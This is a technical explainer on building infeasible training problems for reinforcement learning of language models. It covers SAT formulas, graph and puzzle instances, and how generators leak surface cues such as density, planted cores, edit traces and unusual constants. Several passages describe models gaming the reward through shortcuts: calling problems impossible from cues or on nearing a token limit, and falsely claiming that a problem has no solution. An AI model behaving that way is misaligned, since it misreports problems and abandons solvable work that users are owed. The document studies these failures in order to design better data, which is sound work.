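# Surface cues that reveal infeasible training problems, and tests for shortcut learning

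## Infeasible training problems and what a shortcut is

An infeasible training problem is a puzzle, formula or other task that provably has no solution and that developers deliberately include in a language model's training data. The model earns a reward for correctly stating that no solution exists. These problems usually come from a generator, a program that produces many instances (single problems, such as one maze or one logical formula) and correctly labels each as feasible or infeasible. Generators often use different procedures to make feasible and infeasible instances, which can create superficial differences between the two. A model can then learn to tell them apart by these differences without learning to determine whether a solution exists.

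### Why developers reward the verdict "impossible"

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. In the simplest version, a correct solution earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The response "this has no solution" then earns 0 even when it is true, so a wild guess never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this reward on factual questions, and the model's abstention rate fell to zero early in training.

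Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, saw a similar loss with puzzles and competition mathematics. They trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on feasible instances only. Its accuracy on feasible test problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, but the share of infeasible problems it recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. This loss did not occur in a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose recognition rose from 38.8% to 62.6% after training on feasible data alone. With infeasible training data, it reached 84.8%.

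If wrong answers are penalized and "I don't know" scores zero, the penalty must be large to make abstaining worthwhile. For a model that answers correctly with probability p, it must exceed p/(1−p). In an experiment on grade-school mathematics in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), p was 0.701, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. With penalties below that, the trained models abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems, compared with 2% before training. Unlike "I don't know", which is a statement about the model, "no solution exists" is a statement about the problem, and a program can mark it right or wrong if the generator supplies the label.

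Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, replaced 10% of a mathematics training set with unanswerable variants and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. After this training, three of their four models refused 73% to 90% of held-out unanswerable problems, compared with 2% or less after ordinary training. The fourth, a small mathematics model, showed little change in its refusal rate. Accuracy on answerable problems fell somewhat. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported using the same idea. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible, for instance with tools deliberately disabled, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish.

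Shi and colleagues used language models to rewrite answerable problems as unanswerable ones. In a sample they checked by hand, only about 87% of the rewrites by the better of two models were correct. Rewarding refusal on the incorrect rewrites teaches a model to refuse when it shouldn't. Logical puzzles avoid these labeling errors because a program can determine whether each puzzle is solvable.

### Satisfiability as the standard example

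The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Three variables, x, y and z, have eight possible assignments. The clause "x or y or z" is false only when all three variables are false. Every other clause with one literal for each variable also rules out exactly one assignment.

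| Clause | Assignment it rules out (x, y, z) |
|---|---|
| x or y or z | false, false, false |
| x or y or not z | false, false, true |
| x or not y or z | false, true, false |
| x or not y or not z | false, true, true |
| not x or y or z | true, false, false |
| not x or y or not z | true, false, true |
| not x or not y or z | true, true, false |
| not x or not y or not z | true, true, true |

The formula with all eight clauses is infeasible. Without the last clause it is feasible, and setting everything to true is its only solution.

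Each label has its own kind of certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check quickly. For the seven-clause formula, the certificate is the solution, which the program checks against all seven clauses. For the eight-clause formula, it is the table, which is a refutation because it lists a failing clause for every assignment. Listing every assignment is impractical with many variables, so refutations are usually chains of deductions. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) has a small example with five variables and six two-literal clauses. If the first variable is true, the clauses force the second to be false, then the third to be true, then the first to be false. If the first is false, another three deductions force it to be true. These six deductions rule out all 32 assignments.

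If the eight clauses from the table are mixed with four hundred clauses about other variables, the problem is still infeasible, because extra clauses can only remove solutions. The eight clauses are an unsatisfiable core, a subset that has no solution on its own. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) points out that a core needs at least eight clauses when every clause contains three distinct variables. Each clause excludes exactly one eighth of all assignments, so seven clauses cannot exclude them all. In some formulas, even the smallest core contains a large share of the clauses.

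Clause density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, predicts the label very well for random formulas with three literals per clause. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) drew 320 random formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities and labelled them with a solver. All were feasible at density 3.5, but the feasible share dropped steeply around 4.26 and approached zero at the higher densities. The drop sharpens as formulas grow. More than twenty years ago, in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina used methods from statistical physics to predict the location of the threshold, and mathematicians have recently proved much of the prediction. In *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, Vorobyev (2026) lowered the proven upper bound from 4.4898 to 4.268, with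 a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. A month later, in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) lowered it to the predicted value, about 4.26678. They credit Carenini with proving that a sharp threshold exists.

A developer who wants infeasible instances with reliable labels has three routes:

- Sample instances and run a solver on each, as Peng and colleagues did for Game24 (combine the given numbers by arithmetic to make 24), where they kept the number sets for which exhaustive search found no solution.
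- Build the instance around a contradiction, as Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, did by planting a core like the one in the table and adding filler clauses.
- Mutate a feasible instance, as Peng and colleagues did when they blocked a solvable maze at a junction that every route to the exit had to cross.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a property of an instance that takes little computation to detect and predicts the label because of how the generator made the instance. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue and fails when the cue is absent or misleading.

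The planted core shows how similar a shortcut can be to valid reasoning. A model that finds all eight sign patterns over some three variables has found a proof of infeasibility, whatever the formula's source. A model that only detects that the same three variables often appear together may do just as well on the generator's output. But a formula with only seven of the eight patterns can have a solution, and the second model will still label it infeasible.

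The general idea is older than this kind of training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from image recognition, language and medicine, and defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. In a real case, a pneumonia classifier identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Psychologists had already seen similar behaviour in animals, such as rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a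 maze but were smelling the paint.

Geirhos and colleagues stress that the usual held-out test cannot expose shortcuts. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, a model can score well by judging shape, corner or the number of white pixels. Similarly, with infeasible problems, we would expect high accuracy on fresh instances from the training generator whether a model reasons or relies on surface cues left by the generator.

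The link between clause density and feasibility is partly real. Adding a clause can remove solutions but never create them, so a dense random formula is more likely to be infeasible, and someone solving such formulas by hand could sensibly use density to decide where to look first. But density alone doesn't prove whether a given formula is feasible. A formula with a hundred variables that contains only the eight-clause core is infeasible at a density of 0.08. A generator can also produce feasible formulas with densities far above 4.26 by choosing a solution first and adding only clauses that agree with it. Exceptions are easy to find even without special construction. Zhang and colleagues sampled formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0 and discarded the feasible ones, collecting 70 infeasible formulas at each of 13 sizes.

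Density becomes a cue when the generator makes it more predictive of feasibility than it is in the problems the model will later face. A variable's name and a clause's position in the list have no bearing on feasibility, so any correlation between them and feasibility comes from the generator.

### Measuring how much a feature leaks

One number serves for all such features. Assume balanced data, half feasible and half infeasible. Let P(v) be the share of feasible instances in which the feature has the value v, and Q(v) the corresponding share of infeasible instances. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

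TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

with the sum running over all values. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when no value occurs in both classes. The best accuracy that any rule can reach from this feature alone is

½ + TV/2.

A rule that answers "infeasible" whenever the feature falls in a set A of values is right on a share Q(A) of the infeasible instances and a share 1 − P(A) of the feasible ones. On balanced data, its accuracy is the average of the two shares, ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A)). The difference Q(A) − P(A) is largest, and equals TV, when A contains exactly the values that are more common among infeasible instances.

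Here is an example with invented figures, for a dataset whose infeasible formulas tend to be denser:

| Density | Share of feasible | Share of infeasible | Absolute difference | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | feasible |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | either |
| above 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | infeasible |

The differences add up to 0.80, so TV is 0.40 and the best accuracy from density alone is 0.70. A model that scores 70% on this dataset may have learned only to count clauses.

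If the data are not balanced, the formula gives the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Whether or not the data are balanced, features that leak nothing individually can determine the label together. For example, suppose half the feasible formulas have 100 variables and 400 clauses and the other half have 200 and 800, while half the infeasible ones have 100 and 800 and the other half have 200 and 400. Variable count and clause count each have a TV of 0, but their ratio determines the label. The complete instance, taken as one feature, always has a TV of 1 because it determines the label, so leakage is only informative for features that take little computation. Distinguishing a generator's artefact from a property with a real bearing on feasibility requires knowledge of the problem as well as the TV.

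### What a model loses by taking the shortcut

Training pushes towards cues because they pay. "Impossible" is a short answer, and a search for a solution is long and often fails. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, describes a natural bias towards "lazy refusal" for this reason. Peng and colleagues work out the incentive for infeasible problems. Let ε be the chance that the model solves a feasible instance, p its belief that the instance is infeasible, and ρ the reward, zero or negative, for wrongly declaring a feasible instance impossible. An attempt earns (1−p)ε on average, and the declaration earns p + (1−p)ρ. Attempting is better only if

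p < (ε − ρ)/(1 + ε − ρ).

With ε = 0.1 and their penalty of −0.5, the limit is 0.375. On balanced data, a model without any cue has p = 0.5, so its best policy is to call every problem impossible, for an average reward of 0.25. If the model can use the density feature from the invented table, it attempts a solution in the lowest band, where p is only 0.17, and declares impossibility elsewhere. This raises its average reward to 0.35. A perfect cue would raise it to 0.55, the same as for a model with equal solving skill that could prove every impossibility, so the reward curve would not distinguish the two models.

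A model that has learned the shortcut can make two kinds of error on other problems. It says that no solution exists and stops looking when a feasible problem contains the cue. When an infeasible problem lacks the cue, the model keeps searching or invents a solution, which the infeasible training problems were meant to prevent.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice, because poor transfer has more than one possible cause. After full training, Peng and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model recognised 87.5% of the infeasible instances in their main test set. On the 8-Puzzle, a sliding-tile game absent from its training data, it recognised 15.8%, up from zero. Either a learned cue or the puzzle's difficulty could explain that gap, since the model also solved only 26.4% of the feasible 8-Puzzle instances. On logic-grid puzzles, which were also absent from training, recognition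 of infeasible instances rose from 69% to 87%.

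## Cues that generators leave in infeasible instances

How the generator works determines whether a cue could explain results like those of Peng and colleagues. Most cues come from a single construction step, such as adding a clause, planting a contradiction or changing a number. A developer can usually predict the cues by going through these steps.

### Size

Suppose every feasible formula in a dataset has 200 clauses, and the generator makes the infeasible ones by adding one clause to a feasible formula. Every infeasible formula then has 201 clauses, so a model can classify all the formulas correctly from the clause count alone. In DIMACS, the standard text format for such formulas, a header line gives the number of variables and clauses, so the model doesn't have to count them.

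The same mutation leaks almost no information if the sizes vary. If the feasible formulas have between 180 and 220 clauses, with each of the 41 sizes equally common, the infeasible ones have between 181 and 221. The sizes from 181 to 220 are equally common in both classes, so only 180 and 221 contribute to the total variation distance, which is ½(1/41 + 1/41) = 1/41. The best accuracy from size alone is ½ + 1/82, or about 51.2%.

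This works only if nothing else in the formula reveals its original size. If a generator produces formulas of many sizes but always writes exactly four clauses per variable, a mutated formula has one more clause than four times its number of variables, and the model returns to 100% accuracy.

The test set of Zhang and colleagues contains a weak form of this cue. They made infeasible formulas feasible by trying three edits in order until one worked: flip the sign of a literal, swap one variable for another, or delete a clause. With 100 variables, their infeasible formulas have 350, 360, 370, 380, 390 or 400 clauses, so deleting a clause leaves a count ending in 9, which identifies the formula as feasible. The first two edits don't change the count, so only the pairs that needed a deletion contain the cue. The cue did no harm in their study, which tested existing models, but anyone who reuses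 the method for training data should leave out the deletions.

Problem size can also become a cue without any mutation. Peng and colleagues' UnsolvableQA dataset includes Game24 problems with four, five or six numbers between 1 and 13. More numbers allow many more arithmetic expressions, so sets that cannot make 24 become rarer. Unless the generator balances the labels separately for each count, a set of four numbers is more likely to be infeasible than a set of six.

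### Density

The easiest way to get labels for random formulas is to sample the feasible ones well below the threshold density of 4.26 and the infeasible ones well above it. A model can then recover the label by dividing the number of clauses by the number of variables, both of which are in the header. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested language models on two such random families, with feasible formulas at a density of about 3 and infeasible ones at about 6. This is a reasonable control in a test, but training on these two families would reward a model for computing the density. *Arbitrarily Large Labelled Random Satisfiability Formulas for Machine Learning Training* (Achlioptas, Daswaney and Papakonstantinou, 2022) gave both classes the same density so that it would not reveal the label.

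Language models don't seem to use density before such training. The three models in Verma's main comparison recognised 27%, 0% and 2% of the infeasible formulas at density 6. Most of the 12 models that Zhang and colleagues tested called nearly every formula feasible whatever its density, so they scored close to 100% at density 3.5 and close to zero at 5.0 and above. But neither study rewarded the models for correct verdicts on such data, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would learn from it.

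Small formulas reach an even split between the labels at a higher density than large ones, so holding the density at 4.26 doesn't solve the problem if the formulas differ in size. G4SATBench, a benchmark for neural networks that predict satisfiability, has equal numbers of feasible and infeasible formulas at each difficulty level. Its formulas with 10 to 40 variables have an average density of 4.59, and those with 200 to 300 variables have 4.26. A generator that used 4.26 throughout would make most of the small formulas feasible, so the number of variables would become a cue.

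### Embedded contradictions

Solvers need a long time to label large random formulas near the threshold. With 250 variables, sampling and solving took Gal and colleagues about four seconds for each pair of one feasible and one infeasible formula. Their own generator took nine milliseconds, because it builds the label in. It makes an infeasible formula in four steps:

1. Draw a random reference assignment of true and false to all variables.
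2. Look up the most common clause length, w, in the benchmark that the data should resemble, and pick w variables.
3. Write all 2^w clauses over these variables, one for each pattern of signs. No assignment satisfies all of them.
4. Add filler clauses until the formula has the desired size. For each one, draw the length, the variables and the "slack" from the benchmark's statistics, and choose the signs to fit.

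The slack of a clause is the number of its literals that the reference assignment makes true, minus the one needed to satisfy the clause.

With w = 3, the core consists of eight clauses on the same three variables, which almost never occurs by chance. A hundred variables form 161,700 triples, and 426 clauses form 90,525 pairs, so a uniformly random formula of this size contains an average of 90,525/161,700 ≈ 0.56 pairs of clauses that share a triple. Three clauses share a triple in about one formula in 2,000. A program that counts the clauses on each triple can therefore find the core in a single pass. It can stop at the third clause on the same triple, before it has read enough sign patterns to prove the formula unsatisfiable.

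The core can also stand out by its position and its variables. The generator writes it first, so it takes up the first eight lines unless the developer shuffles the clauses. In Gal and colleagues' example, the filler clauses use none of the core's variables. In a larger formula built like that, each core variable would appear in exactly eight clauses, four times with each sign, and never with a variable from outside the core, whereas a variable in a random formula with 426 clauses and 100 variables appears 12.8 times on average.

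Gal and colleagues closely matched the slack of their formulas to that of G4SATBench, but for the infeasible formulas they compared only the filler clauses, not the core. Including the core would hardly have changed the result, because it makes up only eight of the 426 clauses, or less than 2%. A statistic averaged over the whole formula can therefore match almost perfectly even when a few clauses reveal the label.

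It is unclear whether networks trained on this data relied on the core. After training on 10,000 generated formulas, Gal and colleagues' network classified 64.0% of G4SATBench's easy formulas correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained on generated data without matched statistics, accuracy stayed just above 50% however much data they used. A network that had learned only to spot the generator's contradictions would do this badly on a benchmark without them, but so would a network that had learned nothing. Accuracy on fresh formulas from the same generator would help distinguish these cases. Gal and colleagues warn that models may overfit to "artifacts or regularities of the generation algorithm".

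### Traces of an edit

An edit can leave a cue even when the formula's size and density stay the same. If the generator always appends the clause that makes the formula infeasible, that clause is always last. If the generator sorts the clauses before the edit, the new clause breaks the order. The generator can also make a formula infeasible by merging two variables, replacing every y with x. The header's variable count then still includes y, but no clause contains it. In a random formula with 100 variables and 426 clauses, the chance that at least one variable is missing is about 1 in 4,000, so an unused variable almost always means that the formula is infeasible.

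Shuffling the clauses and renaming the variables removes cues that depend on position, and Achlioptas and colleagues did both when they compared pairs of nearly identical formulas. There is some evidence that language models respond to such cues. Verma tested them on pigeonhole formulas, which are infeasible because they require n + 1 pigeons to sit in n holes with no two sharing. Llama 3.3 correctly classified all five formulas in their standard layout, but its accuracy fell to 6.7% when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses and literals. It also classified 18.8% of feasible pigeonhole lookalikes as infeasible, compared with 2.1% of random feasible formulas with the same size and density. Llama 4 did not show this pattern. It failed on all five standard formulas and on nearly all the shuffled ones.

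UnsolvableQA has a wider range of edits. Its 637 training problems and 899 test problems were made using the same kinds of construction. The table gives results, in percent, for Peng and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Problem | How the infeasible version arises | Infeasible recognised | Feasible solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | random numbers, kept if exhaustive search finds no solution | 17.0 → 99.0 | 81.0 → 94.5 |
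| Hamiltonian cycle | structural flaw in the graph | 57.0 → 94.5 | 37.5 → 41.1 |
| Hamiltonian path | structural flaw in the graph | 56.5 → 96.5 | 37.0 → 55.0 |
| Hitori | random grid, kept if a solver finds no solution | 6.5 → 94.5 | 34.5 → 63.5 |
| Maze, easy | obstacle on the route | 55.6 → 98.9 | 32.7 → 96.5 |
| Maze, hard | obstacle on the route | 64.5 → 89.0 | 13.3 → 65.8 |
| Competition mathematics | contradiction written by a language model | 14.8 → 40.4 | 67.9 → 69.6 |

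A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. For a feasible graph, the generator puts the vertices in a random order, joins them into a cycle and adds random edges. For an infeasible graph, it creates a dead end, a bottleneck or a disconnected part, for instance by removing critical edges, and then adds only edges that preserve the flaw.

A Hamiltonian cycle visits every vertex exactly once, entering along one edge and leaving along another. A graph therefore can't have one if it contains a dead end, which is a vertex with fewer than two edges. A bottleneck, which is a vertex whose removal splits the graph, also rules out a Hamiltonian cycle because the cycle would have to pass through it twice. Finding dead ends takes one pass through the list of edges, and a simple search finds bottlenecks almost as quickly.

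Each of these flaws proves infeasibility, so a model can safely answer "infeasible" when it finds one, but it would be wrong to conclude that a graph without them must be feasible. The ten-vertex Petersen graph is connected, has three edges at every vertex and contains no bottleneck, yet it has no Hamiltonian cycle. UnsolvableQA's generator would never produce it as an infeasible example.

After training, the four-billion-parameter model recognised 94.5% of the infeasible cycle problems but solved only 41.1% of the feasible ones. Its recognition rate had risen by 37.5 percentage points and its solving rate by less than four. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the recognition rate rose from 28.0% to 88.0%, while the solving rate fell slightly, from 22.9% to 20.8%. We would expect these results if the models had learned to look for the flaws instead of searching for cycles.

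It is not proof, because finding a cycle is harder than refusing. The larger model also answered "beyond my capabilities" on about 27% of the cycle problems. Such answers can lower the share it solves even if it never wrongly calls a problem impossible. A model can also recognise many infeasible instances by refusing often. The smaller model solved none of the feasible easy mazes, before or after training, yet it recognised 85.6% of the infeasible ones before training and 95.2% after. Interpreting a recognition rate therefore also requires the share of feasible instances that the model wrongly calls impossible.

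Peng and colleagues made mazes infeasible by adding an obstacle on the route, so that they would closely resemble feasible ones. This is a much smaller change than cutting a graph in two, but it may still leave a cue. Programs often draw mazes on a grid where every cell with two odd coordinates is open and the walls are between those cells. An obstacle on one of those open cells would be in a place where feasible mazes never have a wall.

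A generator can leave a cue even if it doesn't edit any instances, as in Hitori. In this puzzle, the player shades cells in a grid of numbers so that no number remains twice in a row or column, no two shaded cells touch, and the unshaded cells stay connected. The generator fills grids at random, keeps those with exactly one solution as feasible and those with none as infeasible, and discards the rest. Grids with few repeated numbers tend to have many solutions, so the generator discards most of them. Among the remaining grids, the infeasible ones probably contain more repetitions, which a model can count without solving the puzzle.

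For mathematics, Peng and colleagues had a language model write the contradictions. It first solved a problem from the AIME, an American school competition, and then planned a contradiction, which was either a condition that conflicts with the others or a reasoning step that breaks a mathematical law. A language model then rewrote the problem around the plan, and a checking model confirmed that the result was impossible. If the checking model could not find the contradiction by itself, it received the plan and tried again.

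In one of these problems, N is the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1000, and the task is to find Q + R. N is 5694, so Q + R is 5 + 694 = 699. The infeasible version adds the condition that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6. The model has to find N to prove the contradiction, but it can suspect one just by noticing that the question doesn't need the added condition.

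The trained model recognised far fewer of these contradictions than of those in the puzzles. The language model's rewrites may have left weaker cues, but the mathematics is also harder, and the training set contained only 32 infeasible mathematics problems.

### Unusual constants

Changing a number is an easy way to make a mathematics problem impossible, but the new number often looks out of place. Suppose a generator draws the sides of triangles from the range 5 to 20 and makes an infeasible version by changing one side to 40. The number 40 alone then determines the label. A model that has learned this shortcut will reject a triangle with sides 38, 39 and 40, even though that triangle is possible.

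The same problem is well documented in software testing. Fuzzers look for bugs by running software on huge numbers of altered inputs. Testers compare fuzzers on programs with known bugs, which a tool called LAVA has been able to insert automatically since 2016. It finds parts of the input that the program hardly uses and adds code that corrupts memory when one of those parts equals a fixed constant. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes this as a "knob and trigger" pattern that relies on "magic values".

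A fuzzer can find these bugs without any insight into what the program does, even though a random guess at a four-byte constant succeeds only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The constant appears in the program's code, so the fuzzer can collect all the constants it finds there in a dictionary and try them as inputs. It can also split the comparison into single bytes, each with only 256 possible values, and get feedback after every correct byte.

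LAVA-M, a set of four small programs with bugs inserted by LAVA, became a popular test for fuzzers. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), relatively simple techniques could find all of its bugs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found all 103 inserted bugs in one version of a program that identifies file types, but none of the 50 known real bugs available to find across all targets. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites later analyses that found LAVA's bugs differed from real vulnerabilities and tended to cause overfitting.

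The inserted bugs also differed in lying closer to the code that the programs run most often, and LAVA's additions used functions named lava_set and lava_get. These names don't help a fuzzer that only runs the program, but a language model that reads the source code could find every bug by searching for them.

Bundt and colleagues also tested bugs with less obvious triggers. Some depended on an equation between three input values, such as xy − z = C, so copying C into the input was no longer enough to trigger them. These newer inserted bugs were harder to find than the old ones, but still much easier to find than real bugs. Replacing the number 40 in the triangle problems with a less conspicuous one should similarly improve the data but leave other differences.

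### Instance hardness

Two formulas of the same size and density can take very different amounts of time to decide. Achlioptas and colleagues note that, at the threshold, feasible random formulas are very easy for modern solvers and infeasible ones are hard. A solver can stop at the first solution, but to prove that there is none, it has to rule out every assignment. So if a solver has searched for a while without finding a solution, the formula is probably infeasible.

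Achlioptas and colleagues built a classifier on this kind of information. They used WalkSAT, a program that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes single variables to repair unsatisfied clauses. The classifier used statistics about a short run, such as the number of clauses still unsatisfied. Without a solution or a refutation, it predicted the labels of threshold formulas with 500 to 600 variables at 86% to 89% accuracy.

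Feasible instances can also be the harder ones. If the generator makes instances infeasible by adding a small contradiction or a dead end, those instances fail at once, while feasible ones need a long search. A model trained on such data can learn to treat difficulty as a sign that a problem has a solution.

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, studied hardness through proof complexity, or how long a refutation has to be. They tested mainly on Tseitin formulas. Such a formula has one variable for each edge of a graph, and its clauses fix whether the count of true edges at each vertex is odd or even. Every edge has two ends, so these counts always add up to an even total. If an odd number of vertices require an odd count, the formula has no solution. In a connected graph, the contradiction depends on every vertex, so dropping the requirement at any one of them makes the rest feasible.

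Jiang and Cai found that Tseitin formulas on different graphs could differ substantially in difficulty for language models even with the same number of clauses. They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong preference for one of the two labels. Their study was preliminary, and as Verma points out, the number of variables and clause length still varied between the families.

Verma made a closer comparison, between formulas built on ladder graphs and formulas built on expanders, which are graphs without poorly connected parts. The two kinds of formula had nearly the same density and the same maximum clause length. Infeasible formulas on expanders need exponentially long refutations in resolution, the proof system behind most solvers, while those on ladders have short ones. The table shows how many times the solver Glucose hit a conflict and backtracked before it decided formulas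 with about 60 variables.

| Formulas | Label | Density | Median conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | feasible | 3 | 2 |
| Random | infeasible | 6 | 43.5 |
| Tseitin on ladders | infeasible | 2.6 | 117 |
| Tseitin on expanders | infeasible | 2.7 | 5,550 |
| Pigeonhole (56 variables) | infeasible | 3.6 | 7,100 |

A rule that labels a formula infeasible after ten conflicts would classify the typical formula in every row correctly. The work a refutation takes also varies by a factor of more than 100 across the infeasible families, so knowing only that a formula is infeasible does little to predict that work.

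Language models don't search as Glucose does, and Verma found no consistent relation between the number of conflicts Glucose encountered and the models' accuracy. On formulas with 12 to 30 variables, two of the three models were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on ladders than on expanders, while the third was 32 points less accurate. Matching solver times between feasible and infeasible instances therefore doesn't guarantee that they are equally difficult for the model.

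The number of tokens (word fragments) a model uses can predict the label more directly. Verma gave Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. It answered correctly on the feasible random formulas. On the infeasible random formulas, all 28 responses with a verdict reached the limit, and only 3.6% were correct. If a developer rewarded this model for saying "impossible" on such data, the easiest way for it to improve would be to say so whenever it neared the limit. It would then also call a feasible problem impossible if the problem needed a long search.

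Models already give up on problems that are too hard for them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 returned an empty proof for one problem, which it described as "too complex to resolve within given constraints". That answer was honest, but training on infeasible instances that are consistently harder than the feasible ones could teach models to claim falsely that such problems have no solution.

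### Cues on the feasible side

Feasible instances can carry marks too. If only they do, the absence of the mark predicts infeasibility just as well.

The best-studied example comes from planted solutions, where the generator picks an assignment first and then draws clauses uniformly from those that the assignment satisfies. A clause on any three variables has eight possible sign patterns. One makes all three literals false under the planted solution, so the generator never uses it. Of the other seven, one has three true literals, three have two, and three have one. That makes 12 true literals out of 21, so each literal agrees with the planted solution with probability 4/7. In a uniformly random formula, the probability is 1/2 for any assignment chosen in advance. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) identifies this imbalance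 as the reason planted formulas are easy.

A model can detect the imbalance from the signs without access to the planted solution. At density 5, each variable appears 15 times on average. In a planted formula, the sign that agrees with the solution appears on average 15/7 ≈ 2.1 more times than the opposite sign, while in a uniformly random formula the two signs are equally common on average. For each variable, take the difference between its positive and negative appearances and square it. The average of these squares is about 15 in a uniformly random formula and 15 + (15/7)² ≈ 19.6 in a planted one. By a rough normal approximation, a cut-off between these values separates the two kinds with a little over 80% accuracy at 100 variables and about 97% at 400. The cue therefore becomes more reliable as formulas get larger and harder to solve.

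The same imbalance helps to find the solution. When there are many clauses, setting each variable to its more frequent sign gives an assignment close to the planted one, and local search quickly reaches a solution from there. Jia and colleagues also found that survey propagation, a solving method from statistical physics, solved uniformly random formulas up to a density of 4.25 and formulas with uniformly planted solutions up to 5.6. A model trained on planted formulas could therefore produce correct solutions by little more than counting signs, and asking it for a certificate would not expose the shortcut. Generators can remove the imbalance by choosing clauses with many true literals less often.

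Planted solutions can also leak in simpler ways. UnsolvableQA's generator creates the edges of the Hamiltonian cycle before it adds the random ones. If a program printed the edges in that order, the first edges listed in every feasible problem would form the cycle.

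## How labels are obtained, and what cheap generators cannot produce

Most of these cues arise because the generator fixes the label first and then builds an instance to match. A developer can instead draw instances without regard to their label and run a solver to label each one. The same procedure then produces both classes, so no construction step leaves a cue in only one of them. But solving large instances can take far too long.

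### What a label costs

Gal and colleagues timed both routes on random formulas with three literals per clause, near the threshold density. For the solver route, they drew formulas and ran CaDiCaL, a state-of-the-art solver, on each until they had one feasible and one infeasible. The table gives the median time per pair in milliseconds.

| Variables | Clauses | Solver | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
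| 50 | 213 | 2.26 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 426 | 8.98 | 3.64 |
| 150 | 639 | 66.1 | 5.47 |
| 200 | 852 | 525 | 7.42 |
| 250 | 1,064 | 4,080 | 9.32 |
| 500 | 2,129 | about 10^8 (extrapolated) | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 4,258 | about 10^16 (extrapolated) | 39.0 |

Up to 100 variables, the solver and construction each take less than a hundredth of a second. Beyond 150, every 50 extra variables multiply the solver's time by about eight, while construction time grows only in proportion to the size of the formula. A million pairs with 250 variables would take about 47 days of computing with the solver and about two and a half hours with construction.

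Gal and colleagues estimated the solver times for the two largest sizes by extending the trend from the smaller ones, which gives about 28 hours for a pair with 500 variables and about 300,000 years for a pair with 1,000. The solver times also leave out the extra work of writing out a refutation for an independent program to check. The two routes also produce different kinds of formula. Anyone who spots the embedded core of a constructed formula can refute it in a few steps, which is not true of a typical infeasible formula from the solver route.

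The exponential growth in the table describes an existing solver and does not apply to every possible algorithm. The exponential time hypothesis, which held that three-literal formulas require exponential time in the worst case, turned out to be false in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, with a proof formalised in Lean. OpenAI proved a similar result independently, but its method does not let developers label data any faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

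Solver time is hardly an obstacle at the problem sizes researchers usually give to language models. Generating 100,000 pairs with a solver takes about 15 minutes at 100 variables. At 250 variables, each pair takes four seconds, which is probably still little compared with the time a model spends on several long attempts at each instance.

### Bias and reach

Solver labelling has its own biases. It preserves any correlations in the distribution the developer samples from, such as the one between density and feasibility. Time limits add another bias, because infeasible formulas near the threshold usually take longer to decide. A developer who discards every formula that exceeds the limit therefore loses mostly infeasible ones, and the infeasible ones that remain are the easiest to refute. Treating a timeout as proof of infeasibility would be worse, because some labels would be false.

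A solver can also guide the construction. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) uses the SR generator, which adds random clauses one at a time and calls a solver after each, until the formula becomes infeasible. Because the contradiction arises from random clauses, it doesn't follow a template. This method requires a solver call for every clause, and feasible SR formulas in the medium tier of G4SATBench contain 680 clauses on average. Most of the calls are easy, though, because a formula with few clauses has many solutions.

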